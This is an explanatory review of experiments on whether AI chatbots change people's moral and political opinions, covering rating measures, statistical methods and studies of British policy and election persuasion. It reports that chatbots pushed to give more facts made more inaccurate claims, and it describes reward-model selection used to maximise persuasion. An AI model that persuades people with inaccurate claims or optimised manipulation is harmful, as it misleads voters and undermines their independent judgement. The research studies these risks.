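# AI chatbots and moral and political opinions: liking, perceived convincingness and actual persuasion

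## What liking, convincingness and persuasion measure

Many people now talk to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT about politics and about right and wrong. A growing number of experiments test whether these conversations change opinions, and most follow a similar procedure. A participant reads a policy statement and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100, say 30. They then chat for ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for the policy, and rate their agreement again, say 43. Finally, they rate the chatbot itself, say 80 out of 100 for how enjoyable it was to talk to and 75 for how convincing it was.

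The participant is invented, but the procedure comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants answered three questions on a 0–100 scale, talked with an AI model for about nine minutes on average, answered the same three questions again and rated the conversation.

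The 80 measures *liking*, which is how much a person says they liked or enjoyed the chatbot. The 75 measures *perceived convincingness*, which is how convincing a person says the chatbot or its message was. Both are judgements of the chatbot, not opinions about the policy. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used one 9-point question for each. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used seven ratings of the conversation partner, including enjoyment, feeling understood, the strength of the partner's arguments and how much the participant had learned. The questionnaire in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) has one item on warmth towards the chatbot and another on whether it "was trying to influence my opinion". The second item measures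 neither liking nor perceived convincingness, since a person can notice an attempt at persuasion and find it unconvincing.

The *persuasive effect* is the difference in later opinion between people randomly assigned to a persuasive conversation and people assigned to a control conversation, usually a chat with an AI about a neutral topic. The choice of control conversation can affect the result. Because the effect is a comparison between groups, researchers can't observe it in any single participant.

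Published work does not always separate perceived convincingness from actual persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of research made public up to October 2025, includes studies that measure a change of opinion or a choice, but also studies that only report scores on a validated persuasion-related scale. It therefore covers both an experiment by Bai and colleagues, in which AI-written arguments for measures such as a carbon tax shifted readers' opinions, and one by Simchon and colleagues, in which people judged political ads more persuasive when the ads matched their personality. The second result is about perceived convincingness and does not show whether the matched ads changed more minds.

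### From one person's change to a persuasive effect

The invented participant moved 13 points towards the policy, but some of that might have happened anyway. People rarely give exactly the same answer twice, and unusually low or high answers tend to move towards the average when the question is asked again, which statisticians call regression to the mean. People may also change their answers because they have spent ten minutes thinking about the subject, or because they guess what the researchers hope to see. To find out how much of the 13 points came from the chatbot's arguments, researchers need people who answered the same questions, after a similar wait, without hearing those arguments.

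The standard formula puts this comparison into one equation:

$$\text{later opinion} = a + b \times \text{earlier opinion} + \text{issue} + \tau \times \text{group} + \text{remainder}$$

*Group* is 1 for people assigned to the persuasive conversation and 0 for those assigned to the control conversation, and τ is the persuasive effect. The constant *a* and the slope *b* predict a person's later opinion from their earlier one, without persuasion. The issue term accounts for some policies being more popular than others, and the remainder is the part of a person's later opinion that the equation doesn't explain. Hackenburg and colleagues used this equation to compare AI with expert human persuaders. They added a term for the number of conversations a participant had already had, and accounted for differences between persuaders and between participants.

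Eight invented people and one issue are enough to work it through.

| Conversation | Earlier opinions | Later opinions | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 27, 43, 59, 75 | +11 |
| Control | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 28, 44, 60, 76 | +2 |

In the control group, later opinion equals 12 plus 0.8 times earlier opinion, so someone who starts at 20 moves up to 28 and someone who starts at 80 moves down to 76. The persuasive group's line has the same slope but is 7 points higher, so τ is 7. The average change in the persuasive group is 11, which overstates the effect. Subtracting the control group's average change of 2 gives 9, which is still too high because the persuasive group happened to start 10 points lower and low starters move up more. Comparing only the later averages, 51 in the persuasive group and 52 in the control group, gives −1, as if the chatbot had lowered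 opinion scores. With large groups and random assignment, the starting averages come out nearly equal and both comparisons between the groups give results close to τ. Adjusting for earlier opinion then mainly makes the estimate more precise.

The participant who went from 30 to 43 is in the top row. The control line predicts 36 for anyone who starts at 30, so 6 of the 13 points would be expected without persuasion. The other 7 don't strictly measure how much persuasion moved this participant, because real answers scatter widely around such lines and nobody can know what this participant would have said after the control conversation.

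Raw before-and-after change can also mislead in real data. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 616 people gave an opinion on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far") before and after a conversation. The control group's average moved 0.22 towards "not far enough". The average moved 0.18 towards "too far" in the group whose chatbot favoured that side, and 1.13 towards "not far enough" in the group whose chatbot favoured the other. By raw change, the second chatbot was about six times as persuasive as the first. Relative to the control group, the shifts were 0.40 and 0.91, so the second chatbot was a little over twice as persuasive.

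### Two kinds of correlation

Whether ratings predict persuasion is really two questions, and they call for different calculations.

A *between-person correlation* shows whether people who rate a chatbot higher also change their opinion more. It matters for judgements about individuals, such as whether an enthusiastic user has probably changed their opinion, or whether a short rating form could identify the users a chatbot has influenced. Researchers can't observe how much a chatbot persuaded any one person, so they correlate ratings with each person's overall opinion change, which includes drift and random noise. The noise pulls the correlation towards zero, so a weak correlation is hard to interpret.

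A *between-condition correlation* measures whether chatbots, prompts or messages with higher average ratings also have larger persuasive effects. It must be high if a developer or regulator wants to use ratings to rank chatbots by persuasive power without running a controlled experiment on each. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports this correlation for a related rating, how much participants said they had learned. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the average rating correlated at 0.87 with the persuasive effect on support for a petition. In a second experiment, with eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.85. These results don't show that participants who reported learning more were also persuaded more, because the correlation across individual participants can differ from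 the between-condition correlation in size and even in sign.

Neither correlation shows by itself that a rating caused anything. Fresh and Shin (2026) point out in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a chatbot, but participants partly shape the conversation that follows. They imagine a therapist and an internet troll who both get a rude chatbot. The therapist soon calms it down, while the troll trades insults with it. Their conversations become very different for reasons that may also affect their political attitudes. The same problem applies to ratings. A curious, good-humoured participant may get better answers from a chatbot, enjoy them more and be more willing to reconsider, in which case liking and opinion change would rise together without either causing the other.

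### Why ratings and opinion change might go together

Liking could change opinions directly, as a shortcut to judgement, and two dual-process theories of persuasion describe how. In the elaboration likelihood model of the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people who think hard about a message take a "central route" and judge it by the quality of its arguments, while people who think little take a "peripheral route" and rely on simple cues. The psychologist Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model similarly distinguishes careful, effortful systematic processing from heuristic processing, which applies ready-made rules. One such rule, given in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), is that "people generally agree with people they like". According to *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2012), people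 prefer heuristic processing, which takes less effort, and think carefully only when they have the time and knowledge to do so and the shortcut leaves them less confident than they want to be. People can also use both modes at once.

In Chaiken's first 1980 experiment, students read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal such as a three-term academic year. Among students who did not expect to discuss the topic later, the likable administrator changed opinions by 2.59 points on a 15-point scale, compared with 1.18 for the unlikable one. Students who expected a discussion responded to the number of arguments, and likability made no reliable difference to them. This contrast between the two groups was not statistically significant, but a second experiment with 80 students found a significant one.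 About ten days after the first experiment, the likable administrator's effect on students who had not expected a discussion had shrunk from 2.59 points to 1.65. If chatbots work the same way, liking should matter most in casual conversations about topics the user cares little about. A ten-minute argument about public policy in a paid study may not be that kind of conversation.

A different explanation is that good arguments can raise ratings and change opinions separately. Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human writing speed and message length, which cut the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points on the 0–100 scale, participants' ratings of its arguments by nearly 12 points, and their enjoyment by about 6. Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment shows that the limits lowered all three,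 but not that lower enjoyment contributed to the loss of persuasion.

A change of opinion may also affect the ratings. Someone who has just been persuaded has a reason to rate the partner who persuaded them as convincing, and perhaps as pleasant too. In the same team's fundraising experiment, participants scored the AI above professional canvassers on all 14 questions about persuasion techniques, from emotional appeal to practical planning. The researchers acknowledge that such uniformly high scores "may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced".

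All of these explanations predict a positive correlation between ratings and persuasion, but an experiment that changes only the chatbot's manner can help distinguish them. If people change their minds because they like the chatbot, a friendlier one with the same arguments should change more minds. If they change their minds because of the arguments, or rate the chatbot higher because their opinion has changed, the friendlier one should get better ratings but be no more persuasive.

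### Why they might not

People who start out opposed to a position have the most room to move toward it, and they may be the least inclined to enjoy being argued with. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average persuasive effect was 9.4 percentage points overall and 15.2 percentage points among participants who had initially disagreed. Someone who already agrees can enjoy the conversation and rate the chatbot highly, yet have no room left to move on the opinion scale. That pattern alone could produce a near-zero or negative correlation between people's ratings of a chatbot and how much it persuades them.

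*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports some change of opinion after 59% of conversations with chatbots that opposed the participant, compared with 33% for chatbots that took the participant's side and 31% for balanced ones. Participants trusted the opposing chatbots significantly less, but often described them as reasoning more strongly. The percentages count changes of opinion without comparing them with a neutral conversation, so they are a weak guide to the size of any persuasive effect.

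Perceived convincingness can also fail to predict persuasion, though it looks like a safer predictor than liking. A person can find a case well argued and still reject it. Chaiken and Ledgerwood also hold that mental shortcuts can shape a judgement without intention or awareness, so someone swayed by a shortcut may see no reason to call the source convincing. Chaiken's 1980 data partly fit this. Making the administrator likable changed some students' opinions, but students' ratings of him mostly had low and nonsignificant correlations with opinion change. The exception was perceived expertise, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.29.

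A difference between perceived persuasiveness and actual opinion change is poor evidence that the two are unrelated. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports that the opinion change it recorded differed substantially from the chatbots' perceived persuasiveness. But its extrovert and introvert chatbots scored almost the same on both measures, with average persuasiveness ratings of 3.63 and 3.58 and average opinion changes of 0.198 and 0.200, so comparing them cannot show whether chatbots rated as more persuasive change opinions more.

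### Moral judgements, attitudes, preferences and actions

Measured persuasion may also depend on what researchers count as an opinion. Teng and colleagues asked, for example, how immoral it is for a manager to promote a relative who performs poorly, and separately how much punishment the manager deserves. Their chatbot was instructed to shift the first judgement and did so, but its influence on the second was limited and inconsistent.

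The political experiments usually measure policy attitudes, such as agreement with a tax or a ban. These suit a 0–100 scale, and many people don't hold them strongly. A candidate preference is a choice between named people, and for many voters it is tied to a party. Noels and colleagues cite work by Potter and colleagues on the 2024 US presidential election, in which nearly 20% of Trump supporters reduced their support after talking with AI models. Reducing support is a much smaller change than switching votes, and the figure is again the share of people who moved, not the difference from a control group.

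Actions are things people do, such as signing a petition or giving money. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points (about 13 more people in every hundred) in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Versions that changed attitudes more did not reliably increase signing more: the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions and 0.18 across eight. With so few conditions, a moderate relationship is still possible (with 15, anything from about −0.5 to +0.5 would fit), but these results don't support using one effect to estimate the other. Self-reported learning, which had closely tracked the effects on attitudes, correlated at −0.15 and −0.16 with the effects on signing. The two effects may differ partly because attitudes shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand,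 while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

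## Research on persuasive messages before chatbots

Health campaigns were using ratings to choose persuasive messages well before anyone could test a chatbot. An agency that wants fewer people to smoke might have thirty possible ads and money to broadcast ten. It can't wait to see which ads make viewers quit, so it asks a sample of smokers how convincing, informative or memorable each one is. Communication researchers call these scores *perceived message effectiveness*. The questions differ from study to study and sometimes include liking, but they are mainly about perceived convincingness. But the agency needs to know each ad's *actual message effectiveness*, meaning its effect on attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

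### Correlations across people and comparisons between messages

The case for trusting the ratings has rested largely on correlations. In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), Dillard, Weber and Vail pooled 40 correlations between ratings and attitudes and found an overall correlation of 0.41 after correcting for unreliable measurement. The correction divides an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. If both scales had a reliability of 0.8, for example, an observed correlation of 0.33 would become 0.41. A correlation of 0.41 means that ratings account for about 17% of the variation in attitudes, which is a lot for a few survey questions. They concluded that ratings are valuable for designing campaigns and when the real effect is hard or impossible to measure. However, they correlated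 ratings with people's attitudes rather than with changes in those attitudes.

In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe looked at the agency's problem more directly, by checking whether the higher-rated of two versions of a message also had the larger measured effect. Across 151 pairs from 35 studies, it did 58% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. O'Keefe also ranked the messages in each study by rating and by effect. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.05.

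The two reviews are compatible, because a correlation across people does not show which message has the higher average. O'Keefe explained this in a later article and rejected a passage in the 2018 review that had treated such correlations as evidence about messages. To illustrate the problem, suppose three people see message A and three others see message B, and each person gives a rating and reports an attitude, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

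| Message | Ratings | Attitudes | Average rating | Average attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 5, 4 | 6, 5, 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 7, 6, 5 | 5, 4, 3 | 6 | 4 |

Among people who saw the same message, those who gave higher ratings always have more favourable attitudes. The correlation across all six is about 0.45, a little above the figure in the 2007 meta-analysis. But message B has the higher average rating and the worse result, so an agency that chose by ratings would broadcast the less effective ad.

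The arithmetic shows how this can happen. A correlation starts from each person's distance from the average rating (here 5.5) multiplied by their distance from the average attitude (4.5). The six products add up to 2.5. Differences among people who saw the same message contribute +4 to that sum, and the difference between the two messages contributes −1.5. Dividing 2.5 by 5.5, which in this example is the total variation in ratings and also in attitudes, gives 0.45. In general,

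$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{(1-v)(1-w)}\; r_{\text{people}} + \sqrt{vw}\; r_{\text{messages}}$$

where *v* is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between messages and *w* is the same share for attitudes. The term r<sub>people</sub> is the correlation among people who saw the same message, and r<sub>messages</sub> is the correlation between the messages' averages. In the example *v* and *w* are both 0.273, r<sub>people</sub> is 1 and r<sub>messages</sub> is −1.

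In practice *w* is usually tiny. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that message writers face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. The typical difference in persuasiveness corresponded to a correlation of about 0.10, so the choice of message accounted for about 1% of the variation in outcomes. Suppose it also accounts for 1% of the variation in ratings, and the correlation between ratings and attitudes among people who saw the same message is 0.41. The pooled correlation would be 0.42 if ratings rank the messages perfectly and 0.40 if they rank them exactly backwards. Ratings may well vary more between messages than attitudes do, but even if the choice of message accounted for 10% of the variation in ratings, the two figures would be 0.42 and 0.36. It would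 therefore be hard to tell from a meta-analysis of pooled correlations whether ratings rank messages perfectly or backwards.

The 58% also looks somewhat better given how small the differences between messages are. A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. With a difference that size and 50 people seeing each message, the truly better message would score higher on measured attitudes only about 84% of the time, so even perfect ratings would appear wrong for about one pair in six. But this kind of random error weakens a positive correlation without eliminating it, and the average correlation between the rankings was slightly below zero. The between-condition correlations for self-reported learning in the chatbot petition experiments were much higher.

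### Why higher ratings go with more favourable attitudes

O'Keefe suggested that ratings may reveal more about the viewer than about the ad. A smoker who has already set a date to quit may find an antismoking ad convincing, while one who doesn't intend to quit dismisses it as stupid. If only the first has quit six months later, the ratings will have predicted quitting even if the ad had no effect on either smoker.

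A good deal of evidence supports the first half of this account. In several tobacco studies, smokers who rated antismoking ads higher were more likely to have tried to quit before, to smoke fewer cigarettes or to have plans to stop already. People who had received the HPV vaccine likewise rated messages promoting it higher than people who hadn't. These differences existed before anyone saw the messages, so the messages can't have caused them.

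Defenders of ratings have argued that judging a message effective helps to persuade people. In *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007), Dillard, Shen and Vail tested whether this judgement leads to persuasion or persuasion leads to the judgement. They used two surveys about messages that appeal to fear (202 and 204 participants) and two studies of 13 public service announcements (140 and 237 participants). The results of all four supported the first explanation over the second, as did those of an experiment with 119 people and two announcements.

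Most of this evidence is weaker than its consistency suggests. The researchers used structural equation models, which represent causes as arrows between variables and test how well those arrows reproduce the correlations in the data. With ratings and attitudes alone, an arrow from ratings to attitudes fits exactly as well as one from attitudes to ratings. Any conclusion about the direction therefore depends on the other variables in the model and on assumptions about how they are connected. Two of the five data sets were also explicitly cross-sectional, with everything measured at one time.

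Longer studies suggest that people's ratings of messages and their beliefs influence each other. Zhao, Delahanty and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived message effectiveness and campaign-targeted beliefs*, followed 1,128 participants in the evaluation of a national youth tobacco campaign through five rounds of surveys. Participants' ratings of the ads in one round predicted the beliefs that the campaign was trying to change in a later round. Participants who already held the beliefs the campaign promoted also went on to rate its ads more highly, which fits O'Keefe's suggestion.

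Tobacco researchers have offered two further replies. A meta-analysis of six studies that followed people over time found that ratings correlated at 0.26 with later intentions to quit and at 0.20 with quitting. Because the ratings came first, quitting could not have caused them, but smokers who were about to quit anyway would produce the same correlation. To reduce this problem, another study scored ads by their average rating across viewers, which one smoker's readiness to quit has little influence on. Each of its 1,139 smokers watched four antismoking ads chosen at random from a set of 100. The researchers presented the results as further support for ratings, but O'Keefe objected that each smoker had seen four ads before stating an intention to quit, so nobody could work out the effect of any single ad.

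The best-designed of these studies, *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either vaping prevention ads from a campaign called The Real Cost or control videos. Participants watched three videos at each of the first three visits, and the researchers measured their susceptibility to vaping at all four visits. By the fourth visit, the adolescents who had seen the ads were less susceptible than the control group. They had also rated their videos higher at the first visit, and first-visit ratings predicted susceptibility at all four visits.

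Ma and colleagues separated two kinds of rating. *Message perceptions* are judgements of an ad's potential to make people attend to it and think about it, while *effects perceptions* are judgements of its potential to change behaviour. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, effects perceptions accounted for the ads' whole effect on susceptibility to vaping (standardised coefficient −0.30), while message perceptions accounted for only part of it (−0.04). Asking people how convincing a chatbot was is closer to measuring message perceptions. Effects perceptions are close to a measure of the outcome itself, because someone who says an ad puts them off vaping has more or less reported a lower susceptibility to vaping.

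The trial shows that the ads worked and that the group that saw them gave higher ratings than the control group gave its videos. But the trial randomized only who saw the ads, not who rated them highly, so readiness could still explain some of the link between ratings and susceptibility. Ratings that distinguish vaping prevention ads from control videos also may not distinguish one prevention ad from another, and campaign designers have to choose among prevention ads.

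### Ratings as a cheap screening tool

The practical argument for ratings is that measuring persuasion directly takes too many participants. *Reliable, valid and efficient evaluation of media messages* (Kim and Cappella, 2019) sets out a procedure for testing messages that relies on ratings of perceived effectiveness and perceived argument strength, and efficiency is a large part of its appeal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two ads' effects on attitudes, researchers need about 390 people per ad, or nearly 12,000 for thirty ads. If they also measure attitudes beforehand, and earlier and later attitudes correlate at 0.8, they need about 140 people per ad, or a little over 4,000 in all. A rating study of thirty ads needs 375 people if each person rates four ads and each ad gets 50 ratings.

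Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how often the ratings identify the better ad. When two ads differ by 0.2 standard deviations, choosing the better one 58% of the time instead of 50% gains 0.016 standard deviations on average. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 30, that is about half a point. Ratings may be better at identifying ads that confuse or offend people, and the differences between ads could be larger in those cases, but O'Keefe's comparison doesn't settle that. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* (2023) introduced a new rating scale for alcohol campaigns, but still described the debate over whether such ratings reveal actual effectiveness as ongoing.

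Researchers can also measure attitudes or intentions directly without measuring behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared attitudes, intentions and behaviour in 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation. The versions that did better on attitudes and intentions tended to do better on behaviour too, and intentions were an especially good guide. In the petition experiments with chatbots, by contrast, effects on attitudes barely tracked effects on signing. O'Keefe's findings also don't support relying on ratings of the message, because an attitude towards quitting smoking is not the same as an opinion of an antismoking ad.

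Research on political advertising still relies on people's opinions of how persuasive ads are. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants, who judged political ads that had appeared on Facebook in the UK. Only some of the ads suited the participant's level of openness to experience, a personality trait. Participants rated the matching ads as more persuasive, and a pop-up warning about targeting made no meaningful difference. The rating scale included "Overall, I like this ad" and a question about whether the participant would click on the link.

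Carrella and colleagues acknowledge O'Keefe's criticism and cite the vaping trial as evidence against it, but the trial isn't strong enough evidence for that. It compared a set of ads with control videos, whereas the claim about targeting concerns fairly small differences between political ads. The rating that accounted for the trial's whole effect was also about behaviour, not about liking an ad. Like the earlier study by Simchon and colleagues, these three studies measured ratings of ads, not changes in political opinion.

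### AI-written messages

Early studies of AI-written persuasion often measured what readers thought of a message rather than whether it changed their attitudes. Some asked readers to rate AI-written advertisements or vaccination messages, with questions such as whether the message gave a reason for getting vaccinated that was important to them. Others varied whether a text was labeled as written by an AI or a human and measured how credible readers found it. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, argued that this work had not yet demonstrated persuasion, because people can come to think better of a message without changing their attitudes. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) For example, a reader can rank an AI's argument above a person's without being persuaded by either.

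Bai and colleagues describe two studies of tailored AI-written messages with conflicting results. In the first, people rated messages as more persuasive when the messages suited their own traits and beliefs. In the second, tailored messages raised support for policies no more than a well-prompted generic message did. The results may differ partly because the first study measured ratings and the second measured policy attitudes, but the studies also used different messages.

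Bai and colleagues ran their own experiments in November and December 2022 with 4,829 Americans, measuring support for a policy before and after each participant read a single message. The first experiment was about banning smoking in public places. GPT-3 wrote 50 messages of about 200 words, and 50 people without professional experience wrote messages from the same instructions, with a $100 bonus for the most persuasive writer. Another 300 people each read five of the AI's messages and picked the one they thought most likely to persuade. The control group read a text on an unrelated subject, such as the history of skiing. Participants answered five questions about the ban on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the groups' support after reading, adjusting for their earlier support.

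The second experiment repeated this design with a ban on assault weapons. The third covered a carbon tax, a larger child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration, and compared AI messages only with the control texts. The table gives the persuasive effects in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Policy | Participants | AI message | Lay person's message | AI message picked by a person |
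|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 1,203 | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban | 2,016 | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Four other policies | 1,610 | 3.15 | not tested | not tested |

All of these effects are statistically significant but small. The difference between AI and lay writers was not significant in either experiment that compared them. More than 94% of the people who read an AI message on assault weapons thought a human had written it, so the effects come from the text and depend little on readers' opinions of AI.

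An exploratory analysis of the first two experiments found that AI messages moved people more if they already supported the policy. The effect grew by 0.05 points for every point of earlier support, so someone who started at 80 would move about 3 points more than someone who started at 20. The analysis found no link between earlier support and the effect of messages by lay writers. It was one of several analyses the researchers tried, so it is weak evidence for a general rule about written messages. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, by contrast, people who had initially disagreed moved the most.

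Participants also rated each message's author. The AI scored about 3.5 points higher than the human authors for being well informed and for being logical, and about 7 points lower for anger. The human authors scored about 9 points higher for storytelling, and there was no reliable difference in warmth. The AI and human messages were about equal in measured persuasion, which neither the logic ratings nor the storytelling ratings alone would have predicted. A mediation analysis suggested that the AI persuaded partly by seeming logical and well informed, and the human authors partly by seeming original, although Bai and colleagues warn that such analyses have a limited ability to identify causes.

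Comparing the messages that people picked with AI messages assigned at random tests more directly whether human rankings can find the more persuasive argument. Across the first two experiments, the picked messages were 0.94 points more persuasive (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 1.88). The pickers may have had some ability to spot the better arguments, but the data are consistent with their having none. Their position was also unusual, because only people who already supported the policy at 60 or above could choose messages, and they were predicting other people's reactions instead of reporting their own.

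Rankings of arguments appeal to AI developers for the same reason that they appeal to people who run health campaigns. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) review research on persuasion and deception by language models. They cite work by Khan and colleagues in which AI judgements of persuasiveness correlated fairly well with human ones, and suggest that AI judges could supply cheap and plentiful feedback for training more persuasive models. But an AI judge that reproduces human rankings will also reproduce people's mistakes about which arguments change attitudes.

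## Experiments on political opinions

Bai and colleagues tested single AI-written messages in 2022 and found that they moved readers by about 2 to 4 points on a 0–100 scale. Conversations with later models have moved people further, often by around 10 points on questions of policy. Most of this evidence comes from three sets of experiments, two on policies in the UK and one mainly on candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland.

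### Conversations about British policies

For their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited adults between December 2024 and May 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant discussed one issue with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular position. Some of the 707 issues came from opinion polls, and the rest came from a list that OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted and the researchers edited. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

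The average effect of 9.4 percentage points covers models ranging from some that run on a laptop to the best available in early 2025. A version of GPT-4o released in March 2025 had an effect of 11.8 points.

Some participants read a 200-word message by an AI model instead of talking with it. Hackenburg and colleagues report that a message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points and a conversation moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. The paper reports the advantages of conversation as 41% and 52%, although 2.9 is about 48% of 6.1. People who talked with the AI also spent longer on the issue and probably read more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the back-and-forth itself.

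An earlier paper, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), instead found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two results may be compatible, because a difference of 3 points is hard to detect. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers need almost 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or about 560 if they also measure opinions beforehand and the two measurements correlate at 0.8.

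The 2025 experiments mainly aimed to find out what makes an AI model more persuasive. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points.

| What changed | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| The developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness | Open models, with and without | 2.3 |
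| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness | Commercial models, with and without | 0.6 |
| Instructions | "Use facts and evidence" against "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | With and without information about the participant | 0.4 |

*Post-training* is the further training that adapts a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points even though they were apparently the same size. This suggests that ordinary product updates can change persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in scale does, but OpenAI has not published what it changed.

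The researchers also did their own post-training. They trained a *reward model*, a second AI that scores possible replies, on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured participants' change of opinion. The AI judges that Jones and Bergen discussed would instead learn from people's judgements of persuasiveness. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A simpler method, training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, produced no reliable gain.

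Personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. Some models received the participant's earlier answers and reasons, and in some versions also their age, party and other details, but no method added more than 1 point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) similarly found no significant advantage for GPT-4 messages written for the individual reader over generic ones.

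Of eight sets of instructions, the one telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Models did worse than with the basic instruction when they were told to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to begin by drawing out and listening to the participant's views. The result for listening doesn't rule out that chatbots persuade mainly by being liked, because the instruction may not have made them more likable, and it left less of the conversation for arguments.

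### More claims, less accuracy

The researchers then counted *fact-checkable claims*, meaning statements someone could check against evidence. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce larger effects, and each additional claim corresponded to an increase of about 0.3 points. The correlation across the eight sets of instructions was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained an estimated 44% of the variability in persuasive effects.

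Many of the extra claims were wrong. Overall, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its scores for a sample of messages agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Reward-model selection also made the open models slightly less accurate.

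False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one condition, the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts, but was no more persuasive. A plausible explanation is that a model pushed to give more facts runs out of accurate ones, and that participants respond to the additional claims whether or not they are true.

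To estimate what someone could achieve by combining the best methods, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations from the most promising conditions. The effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among participants who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained 22 claims on average, about 30% of which were inaccurate, while the typical conversation contained fewer than 6 claims.

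One month after the first study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. The follow-up covered only that model, so it doesn't show whether effects last as long when the chatbot is more persuasive and less accurate.

### Candidates in three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked 2,306 Americans to place themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), then assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The conversations took place in late summer 2024 and lasted about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 2.9 points. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118) produced gaps of 10.0 and 9.9 points.

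These figures are gaps between the effects of two chatbots that argued for opposing sides, with no neutral conversation for comparison. If the two were equally persuasive, each moved people by about half the gap, or 1.4 points in the United States and 5 in Canada and Poland. The raw changes in Poland are consistent with this, since preference for Karol Nawrocki rose by an average of 5.2 points among people whose chatbot supported him. Assuming equal persuasiveness, the Canadian and Polish effects were about half the average effect in the British policy experiments.

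People who initially supported the other side moved further. AFP reports in *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (The Star, 2025) that Trump supporters shifted almost 4 points towards Harris, and that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland shifted by up to 10 points.

American voters probably moved less because they already had firm views of both candidates. Earlier preference was by far the strongest predictor in the regression, which explained 94% of the variation in later preference among Americans, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland.

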